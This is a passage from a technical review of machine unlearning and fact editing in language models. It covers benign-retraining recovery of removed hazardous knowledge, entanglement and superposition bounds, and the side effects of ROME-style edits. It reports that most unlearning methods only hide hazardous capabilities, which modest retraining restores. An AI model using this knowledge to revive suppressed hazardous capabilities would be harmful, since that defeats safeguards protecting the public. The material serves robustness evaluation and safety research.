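They then gave 11 of the unlearned Llama 3.1 models the same modest amount of retraining and measured how much their accuracy on WMDP rose. The three no-op models gained at most 0.6 percentage points. The five models from the two middle classes, which had changed without collapsing, gained between 5.9 and 30.2 points, with RMU at 27.4. The three globally destructive models gained at most 1.2 points.

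The no-op models recovered almost no accuracy on the hazardous questions because unlearning had barely lowered it. The destructive methods had reduced that accuracy to chance, but they had also ruined the models' general abilities, and the retraining wasn't enough to repair them. An evaluator who looked only at the gain from retraining would rate both groups as more robust than RMU. Evaluators therefore need to report recovery together with the accuracy lost during unlearning and the accuracy kept on other subjects.

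Each class describes a particular combination of method, model and data. For example, RMU was a no-op on one model, partially localised on two and collateral dominant on another. Ataee and Triantafillou also warn that a change in their measure does not prove removal, since the model may have suppressed or rerouted the knowledge. Among the 11 models, a larger change on the forget set was associated with more recovery.

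### Other explanations for recovery

After retraining, a model might work out a removed fact from related ones. For example, a model that remembers General Franco's death in November 1975 can infer that Juan Carlos became king that year. Deeb and Roger checked that the retraining facts didn't help with the held-out ones for the invented birthdays, but they couldn't do the same for the historical dates or the WMDP material because they had no model that had never seen them. Still, inference could explain a recovery rate of 88% only if the model could work out nearly every held-out fact this way, which seems unlikely for hundreds of unconnected technical details.

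Transfer can be substantial when F and R are close. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports that image classifiers retrained from scratch without the forget set often still had fairly high accuracy on it. If a method pushes this accuracy to zero, we should expect some recovery. Because retrained networks also differ by chance, *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) compares the relearned accuracy with the range across five retrained networks.

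Retraining might also teach the model only how to take the test. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the retraining text matters a great deal. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and made a model forget ten of the authors. They then tried to bring back those authors' full names with two kinds of harmless text, one containing other questions about the same ten authors and the other asking for the full names of different authors.

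Asking for the names of unrelated people restored the forgotten names much better than asking about the same authors, although only the questions about the same authors mentioned those names. With one method, after enough unlearning, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while the name questions about unrelated people restored the names quickly. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that begins each answer, "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names themselves less. When the researchers reworded the questions used for unlearning in many ways beforehand, the names did not return in the same test, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

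Format can therefore explain how the names came back, but not where they came from. A question about a Taiwanese author does not contain the name of a Kuwaiti one, and since the authors are invented, no other text does either. The names must have stayed in the weights, with the phrase that leads to them suppressed. Format is a more serious problem when evaluators count general overlap in wording as recovery. On a benchmark about Harry Potter, Yoon and colleagues found that meaningless filler text raised the similarity to the original model's answers about as much as text about Harry Potter did. Some of that gain could come from the return of ordinary phrasing rather than knowledge of the books.

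Finally, unlearning may have caused general damage to the model that retraining then repaired. Repair can restore the accuracy that the retained data support, which was about 50% in the aeroplane experiment, but the rise from there to nearly 100% needs another source. Deeb and Roger's main results are also hard to explain as repair, because their unlearned models had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained subjects. If repair brings back an arbitrary fact that is in neither R nor the retraining data, the weights still held that fact and the damage had only blocked access to it.

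### What fast recovery proves

If an unlearned model recovers held-out facts well beyond the level of a comparable model that never saw them, the unlearning method left information about those facts in the model's weights. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of how networks store knowledge, and it applies to most of the methods tested so far. Relearning speed is much weaker evidence, because models trained on filtered data can also learn quickly.

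A long list of failures doesn't show that every method must fail, especially since the failed methods resemble one another. Nearly all of them briefly fine-tune a finished model, and many change mainly the dominant components or the stock phrases, so their failures are closer to one experiment repeated many times than to independent attempts. When researchers changed those shared features, recovery of the information fell, sometimes almost to chance. Networks produced by retraining, filtering or thorough distillation resist recovery even better. The failures also don't rule out that a suitable network exists, or that a practical procedure could reach one.

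The successes call for the same caution, because a model that stays near chance after one kind of retraining may recover the information after another. Xiao and colleagues' model has not yet been tested in the range of settings where the nine older methods failed. A stricter test would run their model and a filtered model of the same size through all of those settings and compare the two on the same held-out facts.

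## Whether shared representations force collateral damage

A method that removed every trace of F could still harm R. Entanglement does not seem to have caused the removal failure in Deeb and Roger's test, but it may explain why nearly every method damages R. If F and R use overlapping directions in the same layer, erasing one seems bound to disturb the other. For one kind of erasure, geometry exactly determines the minimum disturbance.

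### Erasing one of two overlapping directions

Suppose a developer wants to delete feature B from a layer and keep feature A. The layer represents A by the direction u and B by the direction v, both of length 1. Their overlap r is the cosine of the angle between u and v. It is 0 if the directions are at right angles, 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite.

The simplest edit removes the part of every activation that lies along v. This deletes B completely, but it also shortens A to √(1 − r²) of its former length. With r = 0.6, A keeps 80% of its length, and with r = 0.99 it keeps 14%.

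A different linear map can delete v and leave u exactly as it was. *Hidden not Deleted* gives a short proof of what this costs. Let s be the direction in the plane of u and v that is at right angles to v, so that u = rv + √(1 − r²)s. If the map P satisfies Pu = u and Pv = 0, applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − r²)Ps, and therefore

Ps = u / √(1 − r²).

Since s has length 1, the map stretches it by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), and no map that meets both conditions can stretch less. The factor is 1.25 at r = 0.6 and about 7.1 at r = 0.99. At r = 1 or r = −1, no such map exists, because it would have to keep and delete the same line.

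The stretching matters because the layer holds more than A and B. A third feature or some noise along s comes out 7.1 times as large and pointing along u, so later layers would process it as if it were A. A developer can limit the stretching by accepting some change to A. If the map deletes B completely and stretches nothing by more than a factor of K, it must change A by at least 1 − K√(1 − r²) of its length. With r = 0.99 and K = 2, the change is at least 72%. With r = 0.6, a K of 1.25 is enough to keep A intact, so deleting one of two moderately overlapping features causes fairly little collateral damage.

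### When the retained features fill the layer

Retaining many features leaves much less room to remove another than retaining one does. Suppose three features in two dimensions are represented by unit vectors a, b and c at 120 degrees to each other. The vectors sum to zero, so c = −(a + b). A linear map that leaves a and b unchanged must also leave c unchanged, so it cannot remove the third feature.

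The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If the retained directions span the layer, every activation is a combination of them. A linear map that preserves each retained direction also preserves every combination, so it must be the identity, which deletes nothing. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 features, the retained directions would normally span the layer. Even if 500 of the features belonged to F, the other 4,500 would almost certainly be enough.

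A developer who accepts small changes to R can still delete something, and the cost then depends on how much R relies on the deleted directions. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, worked out the minimum for classifiers that must forget whole classes, such as the faces of particular people. For a linear map to stop a linear probe from telling the forgotten classes apart, it has to delete every direction in which their average activations differ. Cai and colleagues define the retain cost as the average squared change in the scores of the retained classes, added up over those classes. The lowest possible cost is

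Σ cos²θᵢ · ρᵢ,

where θᵢ are the angles between the directions to delete and the directions that the retained scores depend on, and ρᵢ measures how strongly the scores depend on each one. With a single direction at 60 degrees and ρ = 8, the cost is at least 0.25 × 8 = 2. It is zero only if all the deleted directions are at right angles to everything the retained scores use.

The formula assumes that activations in each class follow a normal distribution of the same shape, and that the retained activations are spread equally in all directions, which rescaling can achieve. The map that stretches s to preserve u is still subject to this minimum, because retained activations also lie along v and s.

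Cai and colleagues compared the formula with the measured damage from deletion in classifiers of objects, faces and voices, built on two kinds of network. The fit was close, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Deleting the same number of random directions did far less damage, so the damage came from the overlap, not the number of directions removed.

### Erasure that depends on the input

These bounds all assume that the same linear map acts on every input, but networks are nonlinear and their features rarely occur in every combination. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and evidence, gives the example of two features stored in one dimension. If positive numbers stand for A and negative numbers for B, a simple nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly as long as they seldom occur together. But any linear readout leaves at least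 half of the variation in each feature unexplained.

The gap widens as more features are active at once. With k active features, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a layer with nearly k² dimensions. A readout that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a number proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A linear eraser can therefore be unable to separate two features that a sparse readout easily tells apart.

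SCOPE exploits this by erasing only when the input seems to belong to a forgotten class. It replaces the activation z with

z − g(z)Qz,

where Q picks out the part of z along the directions to delete, and the gate g(z) is a number between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 1 if the classifier's highest score is for a forgotten class and close to 0 if it is for a retained one. A perfect gate would delete F at no cost to R, which no fixed linear map can do when the minimum above is positive.

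Real gates make two kinds of error. When the gate opens on a retained input, it damages R. This damage is at most √α times a constant, where α is the gate's average value on retained inputs, so even an α of 1% allows damage of up to a tenth of the constant. When a binary gate stays shut on a forgotten input, the activation passes through unchanged. With 20 forgotten classes and a miss rate of 3%, a probe could identify the forgotten class up to 8% of the time, which is the 5% expected from guessing plus the 3% miss rate.

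Cai and colleagues applied the erasure to make a speech classifier forget ten speakers, then trained a fresh linear probe on the resulting activations. The probe recognised none of the forgotten speakers' recordings, either with the gate always open or with SCOPE's gate. SCOPE's gate raised the probe's accuracy on the retained speakers' recordings from 80.9% to 92.4%. On the most entangled benchmark, with more classes to forget, the gate preserved up to 32.7 percentage points of accuracy on the retained classes.

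SCOPE shows that overlapping representations don't force collateral damage when the erasure can depend on the input. However, it leaves the original network unchanged, and its gate uses that network's scores for the forgotten classes, so the model must still recognise a forgotten speaker. Anyone who holds the weights could remove the gate, so by the standards used for language models, SCOPE suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

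It also removes more than retraining would. In networks trained from scratch without 20 of the speakers, a linear probe could still tell those speakers apart with 98.0% accuracy, because training on R gives the networks a general ability to distinguish voices. SCOPE reduced the probe's accuracy to 1.5%.

Gating would probably be harder for language, because a single question about vaccine design may require knowledge of both hazardous and ordinary biology, whereas each recording in these tests comes from one speaker.

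### Hidden and deleted features in a small network

The autoencoder in *Hidden not Deleted* is small enough that we can trace where a suppressed feature goes. Its input is a list of 16 numbers, each of which is zero 90% of the time. An encoder compresses the list into 4 numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct all 16. In the main experiment, features A and B have opposite directions in the encoder, so r = −1.

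The researchers measured how well the output for B distinguished inputs that contain B from those that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 30 models, the score was 0.853 before any intervention. Deleting the shared axis lowered it to 0.499 but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Training only the decoder to keep B's output small lowered the score to 0.504 and left the error on A unchanged.

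The method that used less compute had only hidden B. In a larger group of 100 models, the researchers restored one parameter, the bias of B's output, to its value before suppression, which raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815. The models then detected B in 35.5% of the inputs containing it and falsely flagged about 1% of the others, so the recovery was partial.

Recovery could never be complete in these models, because some information was missing from the start. A and B share a direction, so the four hidden numbers encode only the difference between them. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same hidden numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can recover both inputs correctly.

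The hiding, by contrast, depended little on sharing. The researchers repeated the experiment with A and B at 15 different angles. When the two directions were at right angles, restoring the bias still raised the score to 0.811, almost the same as when they were opposite. B survived because the researchers had frozen the encoder, which kept representing B whatever the angle between the two directions.

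When the encoder was allowed to train as fast as the decoder, the length of B's direction shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave a score of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still scored 0.722, so some of B's signal remained. It was so faint, however, that adding noise equal to a tenth of the usual activation size reduced that probe's score to 0.502.

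Most surprisingly, B's direction shrank just as much, to 0.0025, without any penalty on B. The researchers started from models with B already suppressed and trained only the 15 other outputs. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its direction kept its full length. B had evidently been interfering with the other outputs, and training shrank its direction to reduce that interference.

A theorem describes this pressure in a simplified case. Let v be B's direction in the hidden layer, σ² the variance of B, n the number of features and H a matrix that measures how strongly the retained outputs respond to each direction. If B is independent of the retained features, their error is

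L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv.

The last term is never negative, so shrinking v can't worsen R. H is zero in directions that don't affect the retained outputs, and training leaves B unchanged there.

In this network, sharing space with R helped to delete B. The error on the retained outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Most of that improvement came from letting the encoder train, since a control that kept reconstructing B reached 0.0165. The result depends on the assumption that B and R are independent. Knowledge of hazardous biology helps a model predict ordinary biology, so training on ordinary biology would tend to preserve it. The study also doesn't show that language models behave the same way.

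### Models trained to be less entangled

The most direct way to test whether entanglement causes damage is to vary it while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-weight language models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They varied entanglement using selective gradient masking but, unlike Shilov and colleagues, never deleted the weights reserved for biology.

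One model trained normally throughout. The others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Entanglement fell as masking increased on all three measures of the distance between biology articles and other articles in the final layer, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the masking. They compared the damage to performance on other text at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

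| Unlearning method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled models |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at biology text, above all where it was most confident | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence, which trains on retained text and rewards distance from the original weights | about 1.3 times |

All three methods did less damage in the less entangled models, which is good evidence that something about how a network organises its knowledge affects the collateral damage. For weight divergence, however, the differences were within the margin of error. For RMU, the model with 20% masking did as well as the least entangled ones, and the damage was very small in every model, so the fourfold difference is between two tiny numbers. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects nearest to biology, the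 other two methods showed the same ordering, but it was less clear for RMU.

Wybitul and colleagues also acknowledge that masking changes more than entanglement. It concentrates biology knowledge in one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each block. An unlearning method might do less damage because its target is concentrated, even if the final layer were as entangled as before. A model that learned biology mostly in those few weights may also know less of it to begin with, so a rise of 0.4 would not mean the same thing in every model. Wybitul and colleagues only partly address this by measuring each rise from the model's own starting point.

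### Overlap in finished language models

Developers of existing models can't choose how their networks trained, so they need to know how much the hazardous and useful directions already overlap. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) estimates this overlap at 0.19 to 0.32 in three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. The figure is the average of cos²θ over the angles between the two sets of directions. If all the angles were equal, a linear map could delete the hazardous directions and keep the useful ones while stretching any vector by a factor of at most 1.11 for an overlap of 0.19, or 1.21 for an overlap of 0.32.

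An average can hide the difficult cases. If two of eight hazardous directions lay entirely within the useful set and the other six were at right angles to it, the average overlap would be 0.25, but no linear map could delete those two without damage. The figure also depends on how many directions count as useful. If the researchers had included every direction that any retained feature uses, the useful set might have filled the layer, making the overlap 1.

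The hazardous directions may partly represent harmful intent, because the researchers found them by pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and comparing the activations. A model could lose that intent while keeping the hazardous knowledge.

The unlearning results are consistent with partially shared representations. On Qwen3-8B, the method lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the score on general benchmarks. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of the general score. Changing 1% of the weights lowered accuracy to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of general ability. Changing 5% lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points and reduced the general ability kept to 91.8%. The first part of the capability could therefore be removed with little loss of general ability, but removing more caused a greater loss.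 Accuracy also remained well above the 25% expected from guessing, and further training on the hazardous subjects restored much of what was lost.

### How much superposition real models have

The argument that retained features span the layer depends on the assumption that real models have many more features than dimensions. Researchers have vigorously disputed that assumption since autumn 2026.

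Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure superposition directly. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Five features count as five if their shares are equal, but as little more than one if a single feature accounts for nearly all the activation. The degree of superposition is the number of effective features divided by the number of neurons, so five equal features in two neurons score 2.5.

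In small networks where the true answer was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. For one early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another, which it describes as 20 times the number of neurons. Even the lower figure would mean about 11 features per neuron. But the count depends on the autoencoder's size and settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way. Another reason for caution is that Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

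In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence, which came largely from an early image classifier called InceptionV1. One famous neuron in that network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. After later design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

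Research on language models supports part of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

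inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replies that the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from a single model. The post tests 23 open models, counting how many neurons each must keep active on a token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, that share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rises about twentyfold, however, so a developer tracing a capability through a larger model has many more of them to examine.

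Whether F and R depend on the same neurons matters more for unlearning than whether those neurons are easy to interpret. A neuron can respond to two features even when their directions are at right angles, if neither direction lines up with a single neuron. A linear map could still delete either feature without affecting the other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between features rather than by the behaviour of neurons.

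Removing one piece of knowledge can damage another even when a neuron has a single clear job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a single concept can be part of unrelated facts. One neuron in a Llama 3.1 model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A developer could therefore understand how the model recalls a fact and still find no neuron used only for that fact.

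Clean neurons at least make it easier to check what unlearning has done. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers examined neurons in published models that were meant to have lost their knowledge of cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge.

The connections between features may be tangled even if the features themselves are not. In a transformer, every block reads from and adds to one shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that even perfectly identified features would have to interact through the residual stream. As a result, two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that is useless or harmful. The paper's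 experiments use a one-layer transformer, so the extent of the problem in large models is unknown.

Researchers know even less about whether networks also compute in superposition, meaning that they perform more operations than they have neurons. A well-known toy model seemed to calculate 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the model's advantage to noise that accidentally mixed the inputs into the target answers. Without the noise, the model did no better than one that calculated 50 of the functions and ignored the rest.

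Taken together, these results make me-too confidence on either side hard to justify.

### Law or product of training

The amount of overlap between the directions that store F and R changes with the data, the network's design and the way it trains. This is evidence against entanglement being a law, which would require every network that learned both to store them in overlapping directions.

*Hidden not Deleted* also reports on 1,200 autoencoders trained without any directions chosen in advance. Features A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature slightly rarer, which may have contributed to the difference. Networks seem to represent two features on the same axis when the two rarely occur together.

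Bereska and colleagues found similar flexibility. Small transformers that sort or reverse a sequence never exceeded one effective feature per neuron. When the researchers gave the models fewer dimensions, they failed instead of packing features more tightly, probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input. In another set of small networks, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half.

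The inequalities for linear maps always hold once training has fixed the directions. They give the minimum damage from one way of editing a finished layer, but they don't limit methods that retrain the encoder or determine how much overlap the next model trained will have.

A layer with more features than dimensions must have some overlap, so a developer can't train it all away. But removing F only requires separating it from R, and the features within R can still overlap with each other. The capacity estimates suggest that a modest set of facts would take up a tiny share of a large model, so storing it separately should take little extra capacity.

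No training method can separate the content that F and R share, such as the cell biology behind a hazardous procedure. Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from history and geography, which share little content with it. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with hazardous and ordinary virology, where it would be much harder to tell avoidable overlap from shared content.

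## Side effects of editing single facts

Editing a single fact often damages other facts that the developer meant to keep, even though one fact is a much smaller target than a subject such as virology. The most common editing methods share a simple formula, so we can calculate where some of this damage comes from.

### A layer as a lookup table

Each feed-forward (MLP) block of a transformer contains two weight matrices. The first turns the block's input into a list of neuron activations, and the second, W, turns those activations into the block's output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) treats the activations as a key and the output as a value. When a model reads "the Eiffel Tower", the activations at the last token of the name form a key k. The output Wk is a value that carries properties of the tower, such as its location in Paris. The same matrix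 W produces the values for all the facts in the block.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps. It first finds the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible. Finally, it replaces W with

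Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the new value and the current one, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C measures how strongly the keys of ordinary text point in each direction. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ least changes the values produced for the sampled keys.

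For any other key k, the edited block gives

Ŵk = Wk + p(v\* − Wk\*), where p = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The overlap p determines how much the edit also shifts the value for k. At p = 0 that value stays the same, and at p = 1 it shifts by as much as the edited one.

C⁻¹ reduces an edit's effect along the directions that ordinary text uses most. Suppose keys have two dimensions, with C equal to 100 in the first, 1 in the second and no cross terms, and k\* is (1, 1). A common key (1, 0) then has an overlap of about 0.01, while a rare key (0, 1) has an overlap of about 0.99. A plain comparison of directions would give 0.5 for both. Because the edit affects rare keys more than common ones, a test on common facts could miss much of the damage.

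### How disturbances add up

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 edits of equal size, and a retained key has an overlap of 0.05 with each. One edit shifts the retained value by 5% of the change it makes to its own target, which the model can probably tolerate. If the 1,000 shifts point in independent directions, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is about 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.6 times the change one edit makes to its target. If they all point the same way, the total is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 times that change. Even the smaller shift could be enough to make the model lose the retained fact.

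Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this sum for a long series of edits and measured p in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. They compared the keys of 128 subjects with one another in every layer of each model and found some overlap in every layer. Most values were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped heavily. Within each of the three model families they compared, values clustered closer to zero in larger models, and later layers generally had more overlap.

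In the first layer of four models, the keys for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky overlapped by more than 0.95. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the overlap was 1.00, so an edit there that made Mayakovsky a native French speaker would do the same to Bukovsky. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also overlapped by 1.00. Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to related meanings, but shared spelling may explain them at least as well, because both pairs end in the same characters and the first layer comes before the model has done much to combine the last token with the rest of the name. Editing methods usually change later layers, where these pairs may overlap less.

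Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. They showed that overlap is widespread and that it must cause interference under this formula, but they didn't vary the overlap to test whether it affects how many edits a model can take before failing. Their claim that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits holds only if the shifts point in similar directions. If the overlaps were centred on zero, some positive and some negative, the total interference would grow more slowly.

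### Consequences that fail to update

An edit can also change too little. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's outputs should also place it in Italy and leave it out of a list of landmarks in Paris. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects.

The formula gives one reason why edits miss the logical consequences of a changed fact. A question about the landmarks of Paris doesn't contain the tower's name, so its keys may have almost no overlap with k\*, and the model still gives the old answer. A question about the tower's country does contain the name, but ROME chose v\* to produce the new city, and that search doesn't require the country to change too. Overlap between keys is a poor guide to logical consequence, since edits can change Bukovsky's native language for no reason and still leave the tower on the list of Parisian landmarks.

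Recent methods have not solved this. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to Olmo-3-7B using Ripple, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built to test ripple effects. AlphaEdit, one of the leading methods, scored 96.7% on the edited facts, 75.1% on generalisation and 33.4% on specificity, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. Their own method scored 97.3%, 74.7% and 42.3%. On CounterFact, a standard benchmark of false edits about separate subjects, both methods had a specificity of about 73%. Both methods therefore had much more trouble limiting their changes when the test facts were closely connected. These averages don't show which kinds of consequence the models missed.

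For some related facts, there is no right answer about whether an edit should change them. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes the 1998 basketball MVP from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It isn't clear whether the edited model should still output that Jordan's team reached the finals that year. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from ambiguity in the requested edit rather than from the network.

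### Representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues built a small artificial world in which every fact has definite consequences. It has 2,048 entities, arranged in three unrelated circular orders, and each fact states which entity lies one to four places away from another in one of the orders. A two-layer transformer trained on these facts recalled between 94% and 99% of them, depending on the circular order. Its activations formed rings that matched the circular orders, and it could infer relations that never appeared directly in its training text.

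The researchers then used ROME to move single entities to false positions. They measured the average loss of accuracy on an order that the edit was supposed to leave alone:

| Distance between the old and new answers | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.9 |
| 2 places | 66.7 |
| 3 places | 75.5 |
| 4 places | 75.4 |

As accuracy fell, the rings broke up, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They measured it as the change in distances between entities' activations, relative to the original distances. Across edits that corrected the model's mistakes, this measure correlated closely with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905).

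A false edit inevitably contradicts other facts in this world, because an entity's neighbours at one distance determine its neighbours at the others. Corrective edits still lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, even though the new answers agreed with everything else the model had learned. A network that had learned this world without mistakes would hold the corrected fact along with all the others, so the damage came from the editing method and doesn't show that no suitable network exists.

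Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They made 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", changing the answer by one, two or three months. Larger changes distorted the ring of months more and lowered the model's scores on a broad reasoning test. They attribute this to the entangled, compressed way networks store facts. But larger changes may require larger updates to the weights, which could cause both the distortion and the lower scores.

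### Collapse after many edits

Early methods broke down quickly when developers made one edit after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the usual course, in which the model first loses facts slowly and then fails altogether. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. With ROME, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in only 64% of cases, where chance would give 50%. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, did little better at 66%. Specificity fell from 89% before editing to 49% with ROME and 52% with MEMIT.

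The problem persists in newer comparisons. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) made edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top-ranked answer. On CounterFact, the success rates of six of the eleven methods they compared had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits on all three models.

Damage from successive edits can compound because each edit changes the weights left by the last one. Once a model can no longer process language properly, further edits start from a broken model. Liu and colleagues found that "history-aware" methods, which penalise changes to the keys of earlier edits, keep working for longer and preserve more of the model's general ability. They prove that this penalty reduces the total change to the weights, as long as the edits don't push the weights in opposing directions.

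### Editing only along unused directions

AlphaEdit takes the protection of retained knowledge further. If the columns of K₀ are the retained keys, and P is a projection that keeps only directions at right angles to all of them, then PK₀ = 0. For any update Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the edit leaves every retained value exactly as it was. The allowed directions form the null space of the retained keys.

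This is a good reply to the claim that edits must cause damage, provided that free directions exist. Fang and colleagues estimate the retained keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 dimensions, and the keys from that many facts can easily span them all. Liu and colleagues note that they usually do, which leaves no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as free if the retained keys have only small components along it.

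Even a small component of a retained key along the nearly free directions can then cause a large side effect. Suppose k\* has length 1 and only a tenth of that length lies in those directions. To make the full change to its target, the update must be ten times as large as an unrestricted one. If a retained key extends just 0.01 along the same free direction, its output shifts by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 of the change intended for k\*. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes how, if the update doesn't grow to compensate, the projection weakens any edit whose key lies mostly along heavily used directions. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a finite sample of keys gives only an approximate projection, which adds further error.

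AlphaEdit still worked much better than its predecessors over 2,000 edits. On Llama 3, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, and its scores on six general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits. But even the first 2,000 edits disturbed many neighbouring facts, lowering specificity from 89% to 68%.

Yang and colleagues found that switching off the projection barely changed the results. In the Llama 3 layer they examined, it removed only a few dozen directions. Most of the protection came from a separate penalty on large updates. Making the projection stricter improved specificity, but far fewer edits succeeded, because the removed directions also carried information needed for the edits. Their own method penalises changes to the individual weights that most affect the model's predictions. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, it raised specificity from 73.3% to 75.7% without making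 the edits less successful.

Liu and colleagues tested how long the protection lasts. Their method, BetaEdit, adds to AlphaEdit a penalty on leaks into pretrained knowledge and a projection that also protects earlier edits. They recalculate the projection every 1,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits that succeeded.

| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
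|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J 6B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J 6B, BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

Llama 3 had probably not run out of directions when AlphaEdit failed. Exactly protecting one earlier edit uses one direction, so 5,000 edits would use about a third of the 14,336 directions. BetaEdit kept the same model working for twice as many edits, so a limit of the network can't have caused the earlier collapse. Without either of its two additions, BetaEdit also fell to zero on Llama 3 by 5,000 edits.

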